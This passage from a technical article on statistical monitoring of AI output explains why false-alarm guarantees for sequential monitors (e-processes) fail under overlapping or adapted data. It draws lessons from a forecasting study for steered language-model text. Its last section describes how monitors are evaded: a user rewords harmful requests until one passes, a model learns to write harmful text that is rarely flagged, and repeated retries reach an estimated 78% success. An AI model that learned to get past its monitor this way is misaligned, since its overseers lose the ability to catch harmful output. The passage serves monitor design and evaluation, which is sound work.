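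The part of the system that reduced the influence of extreme errors on the adapter did work well. On one stream, it cut the extra error caused by artificial spikes from 332% to 15%. A version with a fixed cutoff and no martingale resisted the spikes even better, so the benefit didn't depend on an anytime-valid guarantee.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) identified two reasons why the scores were not exchangeable. The first is that the forecasts overlap. Each covers 96 steps, so two consecutive forecasts are scored against 95 of the same true values. In a simulation with a perfectly specified score, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for that score.

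The second reason explains the alarms on drift-free data. The adapter was still learning how noisy the data were, so its error scores rose steadily. Each of the 11 versions that learned the noise level during the test raised alarms in all 60 runs, while the 8 that held it fixed did so in 1 to 3. The alarms disappeared with a longer warm-up period. But fixing the noise level didn't help on the real streams, where the forecasting models' errors triggered alarms in all 45 runs even without an adapter. Most of those streams were dependent before any adaptation.

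Adaptation could also hide a real change. After Han and colleagues introduced a lasting shift, an e-detector applied to the unadapted model's errors caught it within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. The same detector caught it in none of the runs when applied to the adapter's errors, because the adapter had already adjusted to the shift.

### Which lessons apply to text

Several details are specific to forecasting. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during generation, so there is no noise estimate to converge and no equivalent of the reset that made the errors grow very large. The data streams were also 13,000 to 52,000 steps long, which gave the monitor far more chances to trigger than most generated texts would.

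But overlapping data are common in text monitoring. Ettifouri and colleagues score windows of 64 tokens that advance by 32, so neighbouring windows share half their text. A verifier that rereads the whole text at each step reuses almost all of it. A test that assumes scores within a text are exchangeable is likely to fail in the same way, but an e-process whose null hypothesis allows for the dependence is not.

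Steering can also make the text odd enough to trigger another alarm from the monitor and another round of steering. Ettifouri and colleagues wait two windows after each intervention and allow at most three attempts, which limits the damage but doesn't restore the false-alarm guarantee.

A monitor could avoid the automatic improvement of r|θ|² in the score by reading the internal states of the original, unsteered model. Fan and colleagues already run that model over the steered text to compare its states with the steered ones. The original model might never have written that text, so the monitor's threshold would still need to be checked on steered text.

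Han and Qu recommend running the complete system on data that has nothing wrong with it and publishing the number of alarms. For a language model, this means running good prompts with the monitor, steering and restarts all active. Testing the monitor alone would have missed the problem in the forecasting system.

### Users and models that avoid alarms

The last kind of feedback comes from people and models that adapt to the monitor. A user may reword a harmful request until the answer passes, and a model may learn to write harmful text that the monitor rarely flags. Both lead to more missed detections, but they don't raise the false-alarm rate, which depends only on good generations.

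The loss of power can be severe, as it was for the bad text in the flagged-chunk example that had only 10% of its chunks flagged. Even a user who changes nothing can try again. The e-process misses 26% of bad texts that are 20 chunks long, so the chance that at least one of five independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.74⁵ = 78%.

The false-alarm limit is guaranteed only while the distribution of good generations stays the same. That distribution may change if a developer trains the model to avoid the monitor's flags, or if ordinary users start to phrase innocent requests strangely after a few needless interruptions. The operator then has to recalibrate a fixed threshold, and an e-process keeps its limit only if its null hypothesis still holds for good text.
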